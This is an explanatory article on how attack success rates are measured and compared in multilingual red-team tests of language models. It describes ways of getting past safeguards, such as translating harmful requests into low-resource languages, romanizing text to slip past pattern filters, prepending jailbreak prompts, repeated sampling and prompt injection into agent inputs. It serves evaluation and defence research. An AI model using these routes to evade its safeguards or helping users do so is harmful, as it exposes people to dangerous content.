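# Attack success rate in multilingual red-team tests of deployed language models

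## What is tested and what attack success rate counts

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime. Red teaming means deliberately attacking such a model to find where its safeguards fail. Testers usually report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produced behaviour the developer meant to prevent. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found the measure in 66 of them.

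People use language models in many languages, so some testers now run the same requests in several. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute with public bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

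### Language, script and resource level

A language can be written in more than one script, or writing system. Serbian, for example, uses both Cyrillic and Latin letters. Many people who write Hindi on a phone spell it in Latin letters (romanized text) or mix it with English in one message (code-mixed text). Different languages can also share a script. English, French, Malay and Kiswahili all use Latin letters, and Cantonese and Mandarin both use Chinese characters.

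Resource level describes how much text and training data exist in a language, and is usually graded high, medium or low. English ranks highest, and French, Japanese and Mandarin are also high. Vij and colleagues count Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili as lower-resourced. The number of speakers does not reliably indicate resource level, since about 80 million people speak Telugu as their first language. Neither does script, since Kiswahili uses the same alphabet as English, while Japanese mixes characters and syllabic signs and has plenty of text. If a model fails more often in Telugu than in English, the cause could be the script, the scarcity of text or something else, and we cannot tell which from that comparison alone.

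### One request through the serving stack

A chatbot user reaches the model through the serving stack, which is everything between the user's text and the reply. Suppose a user writes in Bengali to ask for help with a fraud.

The text first meets an input filter. This may be a list of forbidden patterns or a guard model, a separate classifier that blocks requests it scores as harmful. Either kind can depend on language. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports what happened when researchers translated a user's request and left unchanged the action that the guard had to approve or block. Small and open guards changed their decisions, far more than when the researchers reworded the request in English, while frontier guards barely moved. Script matters for the simpler filters: a romanized request can slip past a pattern list and remain perfectly legible to the model,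 according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

If the request passes, the stack puts a system prompt in front of it, which contains standing instructions from the company that runs the service. A chat template adds fixed markers that separate those instructions from the user's words. The system prompt may be in English even when the request is in Bengali. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sent harmful requests in seven languages to Claude Fable 5.1 and found 94.67% of the replies harmless with no system prompt, against 99.53% with the one from its consumer site. The failure rate was therefore about eleven times higher without the system prompt (5.33% against 0.47%). Both figures pool all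 seven languages, so they don't show whether the instructions help as much in Hindi as in English.

The tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, the short pieces that the model processes. Developers usually fit tokenizers to mostly English text, so a Bengali sentence often breaks into more pieces than the same sentence in English.

The inference engine, the software that runs the model, then passes the tokens through the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A trained refusal may or may not appear at this step. The Frontier Model Forum writes that safety training is rarely done in languages other than English, and then only in a few high-resource ones. The quality of Claude Opus 5's output also varies by language, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. A model with limited Bengali could fail both to refuse the fraud request and to help with it.

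The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the sampling settings determine how the engine picks one. A higher temperature makes the engine pick unlikely tokens more often. Another common setting caps the length of the reply in tokens, so it can cut off a Bengali answer earlier than an English one with the same content.

An output filter checks the finished reply, which may not be in the language of the request. Vij and colleagues saw mixed-language replies in every language they tested except English and French. Attackers can also cause a language switch deliberately. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a guard model for replies, tracks a class of attacks that make the model put harmful content into another language, a code block or an encoding.

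An attack on this whole chain succeeds only if it gets past every layer. A tester who records where each successful attack got through learns more than one who records only the total. The red-teaming procedure in *HaloGuard 2.0* records this for an input guard and an output guard. It counts a successful attack as a miss by the input guard if the request was plainly harmful, and as a miss by the output guard if the request was acceptable but the reply turned harmful.

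Many published rates cover only part of the deployed system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that its jailbreak tests, in which testers try to talk the model out of its refusals, measure a single layer, with the production classifiers switched off. Anthropic also ran its seven-language test without its real-time production probes. Testing the model alone is useful because it shows what protection remains if the filters fail, but it does not give the attack success rate for the product as people use it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the product separately, because nobody yet knows whether weaker results outside English come from the model, the classifiers or both. OpenAI also relies on offline detection and on disrupting threats, and a rate computed from replies does not measure the effect of either.

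### What testers send

The red-team workload is the set of test requests together with the languages, scripts, number of attempts and settings. In the joint government exercise, the full set had 699 requests per language: 251 attempts to jailbreak the model or override its instructions, 148 requests about private information, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The organisers translated English datasets by hand and by machine, and had native speakers check the results. For some languages they had only part of the set.

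Some of the 699 requests were harmless. Testers include these to measure over-refusal, because a system that refused everything would have an ASR of zero but be useless. Anthropic measures over-refusal across the same seven languages and 16 policy areas as its harmful requests. Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests without a system prompt and 0.34% with one.

A tester can send a harmful request plainly, to see whether the system recognises harm at all, or disguise it, to see whether the system resists someone trying to get past its safeguards. Disguises include fictional framing, encoding and conversations that approach the goal gradually. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a disguise as a transformation that turns a base request into a new prompt; a plain request is the case where the transformation changes nothing.

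The same Bengali sentence could count as a disguised request in one study and a plain one in another, because studies differ on whether the choice of language is part of the attack. *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, a survey of red teaming by Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), lists translation into a low-resource language as an attack method. In Anthropic's test, Hindi is just the language the user writes in.

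The origin of the disguised requests also affects which models look safe. OpenAI used attacker models to write its fixed set of jailbreaks against earlier GPT models, and warns that those earlier models score worse on the set as a result.

### From replies to a rate

For every reply, a judge decides whether the attacker succeeded. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. Purpura and colleagues define the ASR as the ratio of successful attacks to total attempts. In symbols, with $n$ requests, one reply to each, and $J$ equal to 1 when the judge counts reply $R_i$ to request $P_i$ as a success and 0 otherwise:

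$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)$$

Multilingual studies compute the attack success rate separately for each language. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual safety, computes it for every combination of language, type of disguise and model, then subtracts the English rate to show how far each language differs from English. Its judge translates replies back into English and counts every reply that is not a refusal as a success. Strictly, a reply is a refusal only if the model understood the request and declined it. A reply that is harmless only because the model did not understand the request is non-comprehension, and a judge that looks only for refusals may count it as a successful attack.

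Developers often publish the complement of ASR, such as a harmless response rate. Subtracting it from 100% gives something close to an ASR when the rate measures only safety. The "acceptability rate" of Vij and colleagues also requires a reply to be relevant, so an unacceptable reply may be irrelevant rather than harmful.

Take an invented example. A tester sends 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Kiswahili, once each, and the judge counts 6 successes in English and 15 in Kiswahili. The rates are 6% and 15%. Anyone who concludes that the system is less safe in Kiswahili has accepted a number of choices along the way:

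- The tester chose the requests, and they may not all be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through 160 "harmful" prompts from a published evaluation and found some, such as a question about using adult dating apps, that broke no reasonable reading of the providers' rules. Someone also chose the Kiswahili wording, which may be milder, odder or blunter than the English.
- Each request got one try. With three tries, the judge might find 45 successes in 300 Kiswahili attempts, still 15%, but spread over 28 of the 100 requests, which gives 28% if one success per request is enough. Papers call both figures ASR. Even an exact repeat can give another number, as *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) points out, and with 100 requests chance alone can shift a rate by several points.
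- Another judge might have counted differently. When Wan and colleagues applied eight automated judges to identical replies from two models, the rates ran from 1.9% to 7.7%, and all of those requests were in English.
- The settings include the filters, the system prompt, the temperature, the cap on length and the inference engine. Small conveniences count too: in the joint exercise the testers pasted the system instructions and the attack into one message, which left it unclear to the model which instruction ranked higher.
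- Kiswahili stands in for "not English", and another language might have reversed the finding. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, gives a Llama model with 70 billion parameters an ASR of 11.9% in English, 1.7% in Czech and 1.2% in Dutch. An Olmo model with 32 billion parameters goes the other way on the same test, with 4.1% in English, 15.6% in Bengali and 17.6% in Albanian.

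### Who uses the figure

Developers use attack success rates to compare a new model with the previous one before release, and to see whether a fix worked. Some of their tests involve more than a list of prompts. In one Anthropic test, an attacker model can call the system under test up to 400 times, is told when a safeguard has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else.

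Outside testers do both contract work and independent studies. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, tested Claude Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests. It reported 11 candidate breaks and the circumstances of each, but no percentage. The aim of this kind of red teaming is to find weaknesses, so a single good example is useful however many attempts were made. Academic groups are more likely to rank models. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) ranks seven models on leaderboards, including one for multilingual safety.

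Government institutes use the measure to compare suppliers. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for US reference models. CAISI, the agency's centre for AI testing, assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 for hijacking, in which an email, calendar event or document carries instructions that divert an AI agent from its task. Before measuring, it used a separate set of cases to pick the strongest of 31 public attacks for each model, task and channel. Its ASR therefore describes an attacker who has tested attacks in advance, and a rate averaged over all 31 would be lower.

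### Three views of multilingual results

The evidence most directly suggests that safeguards are weaker outside English. Vij and colleagues found that non-English safeguards lagged slightly, with results within roughly 10 to 15% of the English ones for both models. They also found that protection against jailbreaking was the weakest of the five categories. People who hold this view mostly want more safety training and better filters in more languages.

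Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates (ASRs) rest on comparisons of unlike quantities or on measurements that do not capture what they are supposed to. Their examples do not depend on language, but multilingual tests add translation, and sometimes a less reliable judge, to these difficulties.

Most multilingual tests translate English prompts. The Frontier Model Forum warns that translation introduces stilted wording and shifts in meaning, and can miss harms that have no English counterpart. It favours tests that native speakers write from the start. Vij and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems in their own exercise, where English names left in translated prompts produced unplanned mixed-language requests, and some prompts referred to Japanese media figures regardless of the test language.

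## The case that safeguards are weaker outside English

A language model learns Zulu or Bengali from whatever text its developer has gathered, often without anyone planning it. It later learns to refuse harmful requests, using a much smaller set of examples, most of them in English. If ability spreads to more languages than refusal does, the model will be able to help with harmful requests in some languages where it does not reliably refuse them. Speakers of those languages may get dangerous answers without trying to, and anyone else can get them with a translation tool.

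The best evidence that safeguards are weaker outside English is a language in which the model's replies are both harmful and coherent. A fall in refusals alone is weaker evidence, because a model that produces only nonsense in Zulu does not help a Zulu-speaking fraudster, however rarely it refuses.

### GPT-4 in twelve languages

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) reported an attack success rate in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that is still quoted in other papers. They used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public English test set, into 12 languages. They sent each translation to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at temperature zero, without disguising the request, and translated the replies back into English. Human annotators then judged whether GPT-4 had engaged with the request, refused it, or given an unclear answer. The attack success rate is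 the share of replies in which it engaged.

GPT-4 engaged with five of 520 harmful requests in English, or 0.96%. The headline figure for low-resource languages is 79.04%, but it counts a request as a success if GPT-4 engaged with it in any one of four languages. The rate for each language alone is much lower.

| Resource level | Rate in each language (%) | Mean of the four (%) | Success in any of the four (%) |
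|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Zulu 53.08, Scots Gaelic 43.08, Hmong 28.85, Guarani 15.96 | 35.2 | 79.04 |
| Medium | Bengali 13.27, Thai 10.38, Hebrew 7.12, Ukrainian 2.31 | 8.3 | 21.92 |
| High, without English | Hindi 6.54, Arabic 3.65, Mandarin 2.69, Italian 0.58 | 3.4 | 10.96 |

The 79% rate therefore allows four tries, while the rate of less than 1% allows only one. A patient attacker with a translation tool can try several languages, so 79% is a reasonable estimate of their success rate against GPT-4 in 2023. It overstates the exposure of someone who writes only in Guarani, where the rate was 16%. With the same number of tries on each side, the gap is smaller but still large. Attacks succeed about seven times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones (79% against 11%), or about ten times as often on the single-language averages.

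The combined rate also shows how much an attacker gains by switching languages. If success in each language had been independent of success in the others, the combined rate would have been 84%. It was 79%, so each extra language worked almost like an independent attempt.

Later papers tend to drop the qualification. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 50 papers, compares the 79% with rates below 15% for high-resource languages. But the 79% combines results from four languages, while the rates below 15% are for individual languages.

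Hmong and Guarani have lower attack success rates than Zulu, but refusals do not explain the difference. GPT-4 refused 5% of the Hmong requests and 18% of the Guarani ones, against 17% in Zulu. About two thirds of the Hmong and Guarani replies were unclear. GPT-4 often named the language or translated the request into English instead of answering. It also misread some requests, for example taking a request for a hacking script to be about a play. These attacks failed because GPT-4 did not understand the requests. Yong and colleagues did not establish whether bad translations or GPT-4's weak grasp of the languages caused the unclear replies.

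Many of the replies that engaged with the request were coherent and harmful once translated back into English. They were less detailed than the replies to a well-known English jailbreak prompt, which succeeded 56% of the time.

### MultiJail

Machine translation is an obvious possible cause of these results. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) avoided it in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* by hiring native speakers to translate the prompts. Their dataset, MultiJail, has 315 English requests, 300 from a set published by Anthropic and 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The translators put each one into nine other languages, for 3,150 prompts in all. Deng and colleagues graded languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. High-resource languages have more than 1%, low-resource languages have less than 0.1%, and those in between are medium-resource.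 They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the same June 2023 version of GPT-4. Google Translate turned the replies into English, and GPT-4 then labelled them safe, unsafe or invalid.

The tests covered two scenarios. In the "unintentional" scenario, a user makes the request in their own language. In the "intentional" scenario, an attacker puts an English jailbreak prompt from a public website before the translated request.

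| Unsafe replies (%) | English | High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, plain request | 0.63 | 4.34 | 11.32 | 14.92 |
| GPT-4, plain request | 0.95 | 3.60 | 4.13 | 10.16 |
| ChatGPT, with jailbreak | 72.06 | 81.90 | 81.48 | 79.37 |
| GPT-4, with jailbreak | 28.25 | 40.21 | 37.14 | 44.76 |

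The paper's best-known finding is that prompts in low-resource languages are about three times as likely to produce harmful content as prompts in high-resource languages other than English. Compared with English prompts, they are about 11 times as likely to do so with GPT-4 and 24 times with ChatGPT, but neither ratio is reliable because GPT-4 gave only three unsafe replies in English and ChatGPT only two.

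The rates behind these averages also vary a good deal. ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 28.25% of the Bengali requests but only 7.94% of the Swahili ones, the same as its rate in Vietnamese, a high-resource language. Its rate in Thai, which is in the middle group, was 18.10%. Each group has only three languages, so choosing different ones could easily have changed "three times" to two or five times.

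The two studies can be roughly compared on Bengali, which both tested on the same version of GPT-4. Deng and colleagues found a rate of 12.7% and Yong and colleagues found 13.27%, despite using different requests, translators and judges. One paper classifies Bengali as low-resource and the other as medium-resource. Machine translation also made little difference. When Deng and colleagues replaced the human translations with Google's, ChatGPT's average over the nine languages rose only from 10.19% to 11.15%.

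With the jailbreak added, both models still did worse outside English, but the difference between high- and low-resource languages shrank for GPT-4 and disappeared for ChatGPT. Deng and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak affects the outcome so strongly that language makes little difference. When they translated the jailbreak as well, ChatGPT's average fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the largest drop in the low-resource languages. They attribute this to ChatGPT not fully understanding the instructions. A complicated attack works only if the model can follow it, so the case for weaker safeguards outside English rests mainly on plain requests.

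### Why refusal might not carry over

Yong and colleagues attribute their result to "mismatched generalization", a term from earlier work on jailbreaks for cases where a model has abilities in an area that its safety training does not extend to. They could not test this explanation on GPT-4 because OpenAI had not published how it trained the model.

Deng and colleagues offer some indirect support. They fine-tuned ChatGPT on 500 pairs of requests and replies: 50 in English and their translations into the nine other languages. Unsafe replies to plain requests fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. They did not train a version on the English pairs alone, so the experiment does not prove that the other languages were needed. Accuracy on two general tests also fell, from about 47% to 35%, as the share of safety examples in the training data rose from none to all.

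SeaLLM-v2, a model tuned for Southeast Asian languages, had an unsafe rate of 4.44% in Thai and 6.03% in Javanese, but 26.03% in Bengali and 30.48% in Swahili, two languages its developers had not targeted. We would expect this gap if safety depends on which languages the training covered.

The review by Lemofouet and colleagues adds other possible causes. Pre-training text is uneven across languages, and few datasets record which replies native speakers prefer. They also cite work in which fine-tuning a model on a new language weakened its refusals even though the training data was harmless. A team that adapts an open model to Hausa could therefore weaken its safeguards unintentionally.

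This evidence doesn't show whether a model lacks a usable internal signal that a Burmese request is harmful, or has the signal and still doesn't refuse. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tried to separate these possibilities in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. A selection of the languages shows how much the models differ.

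| Harmful prompts refused (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (high) | 89.5 | 97.9 | 92.7 |
| Japanese (high) | 80.8 | 89.7 | 57.0 |
| Korean (medium) | 77.3 | 88.3 | 50.5 |
| Hindi (medium) | 66.3 | 92.7 | 67.0 |
| Swahili (low) | 22.9 | 86.2 | 38.6 |
| Amharic (low) | 4.4 | 72.7 | 9.8 |
| Burmese (low) | 29.5 | 54.9 | 40.2 |
| Khmer (low) | 31.1 | 74.3 | 44.8 |
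| Sinhala (low) | 41.4 | 67.0 | 40.9 |
| Yoruba (low) | 43.5 | 66.6 | 20.8 |

Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones, so some of these refusals had little to do with whether the prompt was harmful.

To look inside the models, Aziz and colleagues used activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. They averaged the activations for harmful prompts ($\mu_H$) and for harmless prompts ($\mu_N$) in the ten high-resource languages. The difference between the averages gives a direction $v$, and any new prompt $x$ with activation $h(x)$ then gets a harmfulness score $s(x)$:

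$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

The direction can be used to sort prompts, and it also affects how the models behave. Removing it from the activations in high-resource languages cut the refusal rate on harmful prompts to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models.

They then scored prompts in the other languages with the same direction. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So the models carried information about harm even in languages where they rarely refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, and fewer reached the range in which the models usually refuse. Adding more of the direction to the activations restored many of the refusals.

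This suggests a repair that needs fairly little data. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language to set a threshold for a small classifier, then added the direction whenever the classifier flagged a prompt. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. In about two thirds of Qwen's remaining failures, the classifier had correctly flagged the prompt, but Qwen still answered with the direction added.

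These refusal rates are also hard to use as evidence of danger. The three models scored between 23% and 35% on a multiple-choice knowledge test in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Models that weak may fail to refuse an Amharic request and also fail to give a useful answer. The study is good evidence of how refusal breaks down but weaker evidence of how much harm follows, and larger models may work differently.

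### Results from 2026

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026), a safety benchmark from July, gives a more recent comparison across 14 models. It has two prompts for each of 335 kinds of risk, one plain and one that opens with an appeal to authority. Translations into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese bring the total from 670 English prompts to 2,680. A language model scores each reply 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance, so higher scores are safer.

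GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 both in English and across all four languages. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower across all four languages than in English alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped the most, from 0.65 to 0.53, while two DeepSeek models and GPT-4o scored slightly higher across all four languages than in English.

These differences understate the gap, because the four-language average includes the English prompts. Write $E$ for the English score, $N$ for the average of the other three languages and $A$ for the average of all four. Since each language has the same number of prompts,

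$$A = \frac{E + 3N}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N - E = \frac{4}{3}(A - E).$$

The drop of 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore means it scored about 0.16 lower in the other three languages, at roughly 0.49. The average drop of 0.03 becomes about 0.04, which is still small and fits the slight lag that the joint government exercise found.

The *AIR-BENCH Live* results don't show that the 2023 gap has closed, because the benchmark has no prompts in Zulu, Scots Gaelic or Bengali, where the large failures occurred. Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese are all high-resource by the thresholds that Deng and colleagues used, and GPT-4 was already fairly safe in such languages in 2023.

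The two perfect scores should be treated separately because they came entirely from moderation on the developers' interfaces, which blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The scores are encouraging evidence about those filters in four languages, but they don't measure how either model would behave without them. The benchmark also didn't measure how often the filters block harmless requests. Both systems scored 1.00 even on prompts about automated decision-making, where none of the other 12 models scored above 0.21. The filters may be much better at spotting harm there, or they may block far too many harmless requests.

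Developers' reports could show whether the gap persists in current products if they gave results by language. Anthropic pooled its results for Claude Fable 5.1 across seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian). The pooled rates still limit how high the failure rate in any single language could be. If each language had the same number of requests and every failure fell in one language, that language's failure rate would be seven times the pooled rate. That would be about 3.3% on the consumer site, where 0.47% of replies were harmful, and about 37% without a system prompt, where the pooled rate was 5.33%. So the seven languages look well protected on the consumer site, but there could be a large gap between them when the model runs without a system prompt.

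According to *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, results differed only minimally between the same seven languages. This is weak evidence because it is second-hand and includes no figures.

### Languages without published results

A perfect score can be strong evidence about the language tested. If the 670 Spanish prompts were a random sample of similar requests, blocking all of them would make a true failure rate above about 0.5% unlikely in Spanish, but it would not establish the same limit for Yoruba.

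Claude performs well in Yoruba. Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* lists several capability scores for each language. Claude's best score is 98.5% in Yoruba and 99.2% in both Bengali and Swahili, close to its 99.5% in German. The seven-language test of harmful requests doesn't include Yoruba, Bengali, or Swahili. In 2023, many harmful requests in Guarani failed because GPT-4 was poor at the language. A model that works well in Yoruba lacks that protection, so its refusals and filters have to stop harmful requests.

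Better ability may also improve refusals. Of the three models that Aziz and colleagues tested, Gemma had the highest refusal rate in high-resource languages (94.5%) and the smallest drop in low-resource ones (to 70.3%). But one model is weak evidence for a general trend, and a 24-point drop is still large.

Some tests cover more than seven languages, and *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* includes an assessment in 18. Adding languages helps only if testers report each one separately, because a pooled rate over 18 languages could hide a much worse failure in one of them than a pooled rate over seven. To test whether the 2023 result holds for a current system, someone would need to send it plain requests in languages such as Zulu, Amharic and Yoruba, once with the filters on and once with them off, and count unclear replies separately from refusals.

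## The case that most attack success rates cannot be compared

An attack success rate records what happened when testers sent one set of prompts to one system under one set of conditions. Readers usually want to draw a broader conclusion, for example that a chatbot is less safe in Bengali than in English. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published rates often cannot support such conclusions. *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (2024), their early workshop version of the argument, held that people generally should not compare the rates across time, settings or systems. The full paper, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, is less sweeping. It sets out when a comparison is sound and gives examples of unsound comparisons from well-known studies.

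### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those numbers describe the patients in the trial, but anyone who says the new treatment is better is making a claim about other patients too. Statisticians call the observed figure an estimate and the unknown figure for the wider population the estimand. A larger trial brings the estimate closer to its estimand. But if the researchers had compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, the estimands would differ, and adding patients would not make the two rates comparable.

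The estimand behind an attack success rate is the probability that an attack achieves its goal. It depends on three choices: a criterion $s$ for what counts as harmful behaviour, a population $\mathcal{D}$ of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, such as the system's settings and the number of tries. With one try, and $L(P)$ for the system's reply to request $P$, the estimand is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,s(L(P); P) = 1\,\right].$$

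Testers never observe $\alpha$, because they use a list of prompts in place of the population and a judge in place of the criterion. A comparison is therefore sound only if the two estimands are worth comparing and the rates measure them well. Chouldechova and colleagues call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity.

Comparing attack success rates between two languages requires the same criterion for success in both, but not the same procedure. For example, a company that tests for toxic speech in Canada needs one definition of toxic speech but different test material in English and French. An identical procedure doesn't guarantee valid results either, since an intelligence test gives misleading scores if some of the children don't speak the language of the test. So running one list of translated prompts through one judge is not enough to make a Bengali rate comparable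 with an English one.

The choice of population depends on the question. A tester who wants to know whether Bengali speakers get harmful replies more often than English speakers would sample what each group really asks. The result would reflect their requests as well as the safeguards. Testing whether the same request gets through more easily in Bengali requires matched requests of equal difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that difficulty can vary between categories of harm, so a study may use easy prompts for adult content and hard ones for hate speech. Translation can create a similar mismatch between languages if it makes a request vaguer or more blatant, and separating the difficulty of a prompt from the effect of its language requires further statistical modelling.

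The prompts must also be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 prompts for which the original study had reported success rates of 31% to 52% with no attack. That study had concluded that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were over 80% vulnerable in the political activities category. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in that category against OpenAI's policy and found one whose answer would clearly break it, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly fine. Many asked only whether the model could do something.

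Harmless prompts can also make a gap between languages look smaller. Suppose 20 of 100 prompts are harmless, and the model answers them all in both languages, which counts as success. If attacks succeed on 5% of the other 80 in English and 15% in Bengali, the reported rates are 24% and 32%, so the Bengali rate appears only a third higher instead of three times as high.

A judge's mistakes can make measured attack success rates differ when the true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems each fail half the time and a judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. The same can happen when a judge scores one system in two languages.

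### Repeated attempts

The number of tries can change a rate enormously. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A 1% chance per try becomes 63% after 100 tries.

One of the studies that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise reported success rates of 89% for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an older attack called GCG, both against a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to each prompt, and the study sampled one reply to each modified prompt. Generation Exploitation varies the sampling settings instead of the prompt. It sampled eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 for each prompt, and in effect needed only one to succeed. With that many tries, a prompt with a 1% chance per try succeeds 98% of the time, so the two rates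 don't show which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then checked how much the settings themselves mattered by drawing 49 replies per prompt at each setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 climbed as temperature rose. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others, and a small chance on each try becomes a larger chance of at least one success over 49 tries.

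They also sent each of the 160 plain requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, at a very high temperature and with no attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The original study had tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries each. The best method reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but simply repeating a request seems to work about as well as some elaborate attacks.

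A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain harmful requests to the same small Llama 2 model. With one reply each, none succeeded. With 100 replies each at an ordinary temperature, half succeeded at least once according to their model-based judge, and about 42% did in an informal check by hand. They recommend giving unmodified requests as many tries as the attack gets. The 79% figure for GPT-4 combines four low-resource languages and lacks such a baseline. A fair baseline would have used four English wordings, because GPT-4 ran at temperature zero and would have given much the same reply each time to a repeated prompt.

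Prompts rarely all have the same chance of success. If prompt $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ per try, the rate after $k$ tries is the average over the $n$ prompts:

$$\text{ASR}(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

This average grows more slowly than the simple formula predicts, because further attempts add little for prompts that already succeed easily or that almost never do. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had the same 4.7% chance per attempt, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%.

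Differences in how the chance of success is spread across prompts can reverse a comparison between languages. Suppose that in language A 10% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do, while in language B every prompt succeeds 2% of the time. With one attempt per prompt, A has the higher attack success rate, 10% against 2%, but if each prompt gets 50 independent attempts and one success is enough, B has the higher rate, about 64% against 10%.

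| Tries per prompt | Language A (%) | Language B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.6 |
| 6 | 10 | 11.4 |
| 15 | 10 | 26.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 86.7 |

With one try, language A looks five times as dangerous as language B, but from the sixth try on, B looks more dangerous. Someone who asks a harmful question once is more likely to get an answer in A, while an attacker who uses a script to keep retrying will do far better in B. The repairs also differ, because a developer can study the failing prompts in A and train on them, but no group of prompts stands out in B.

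Reversals like this happen in practice. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One randomly changed letters and capitals in the prompt, and the other used a trained model to write a suffix. The random changes did worse with one try but were ahead by the fifteenth, and after 1,000 tries they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, against 75.2% for the suffixes. When Nguyen and colleagues gave two other attacks the same limit of five replies, the first fell from 64% to 16% and the second rose from 32% to 66%. They also changed how one attack searched for prompts, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal.

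Testers don't need 1,000 tries to estimate such a curve. Feng and colleagues assume that the chances $p_i$ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. For large $k$ this gives

$$\text{ASR}(k) \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,k^{-a},$$

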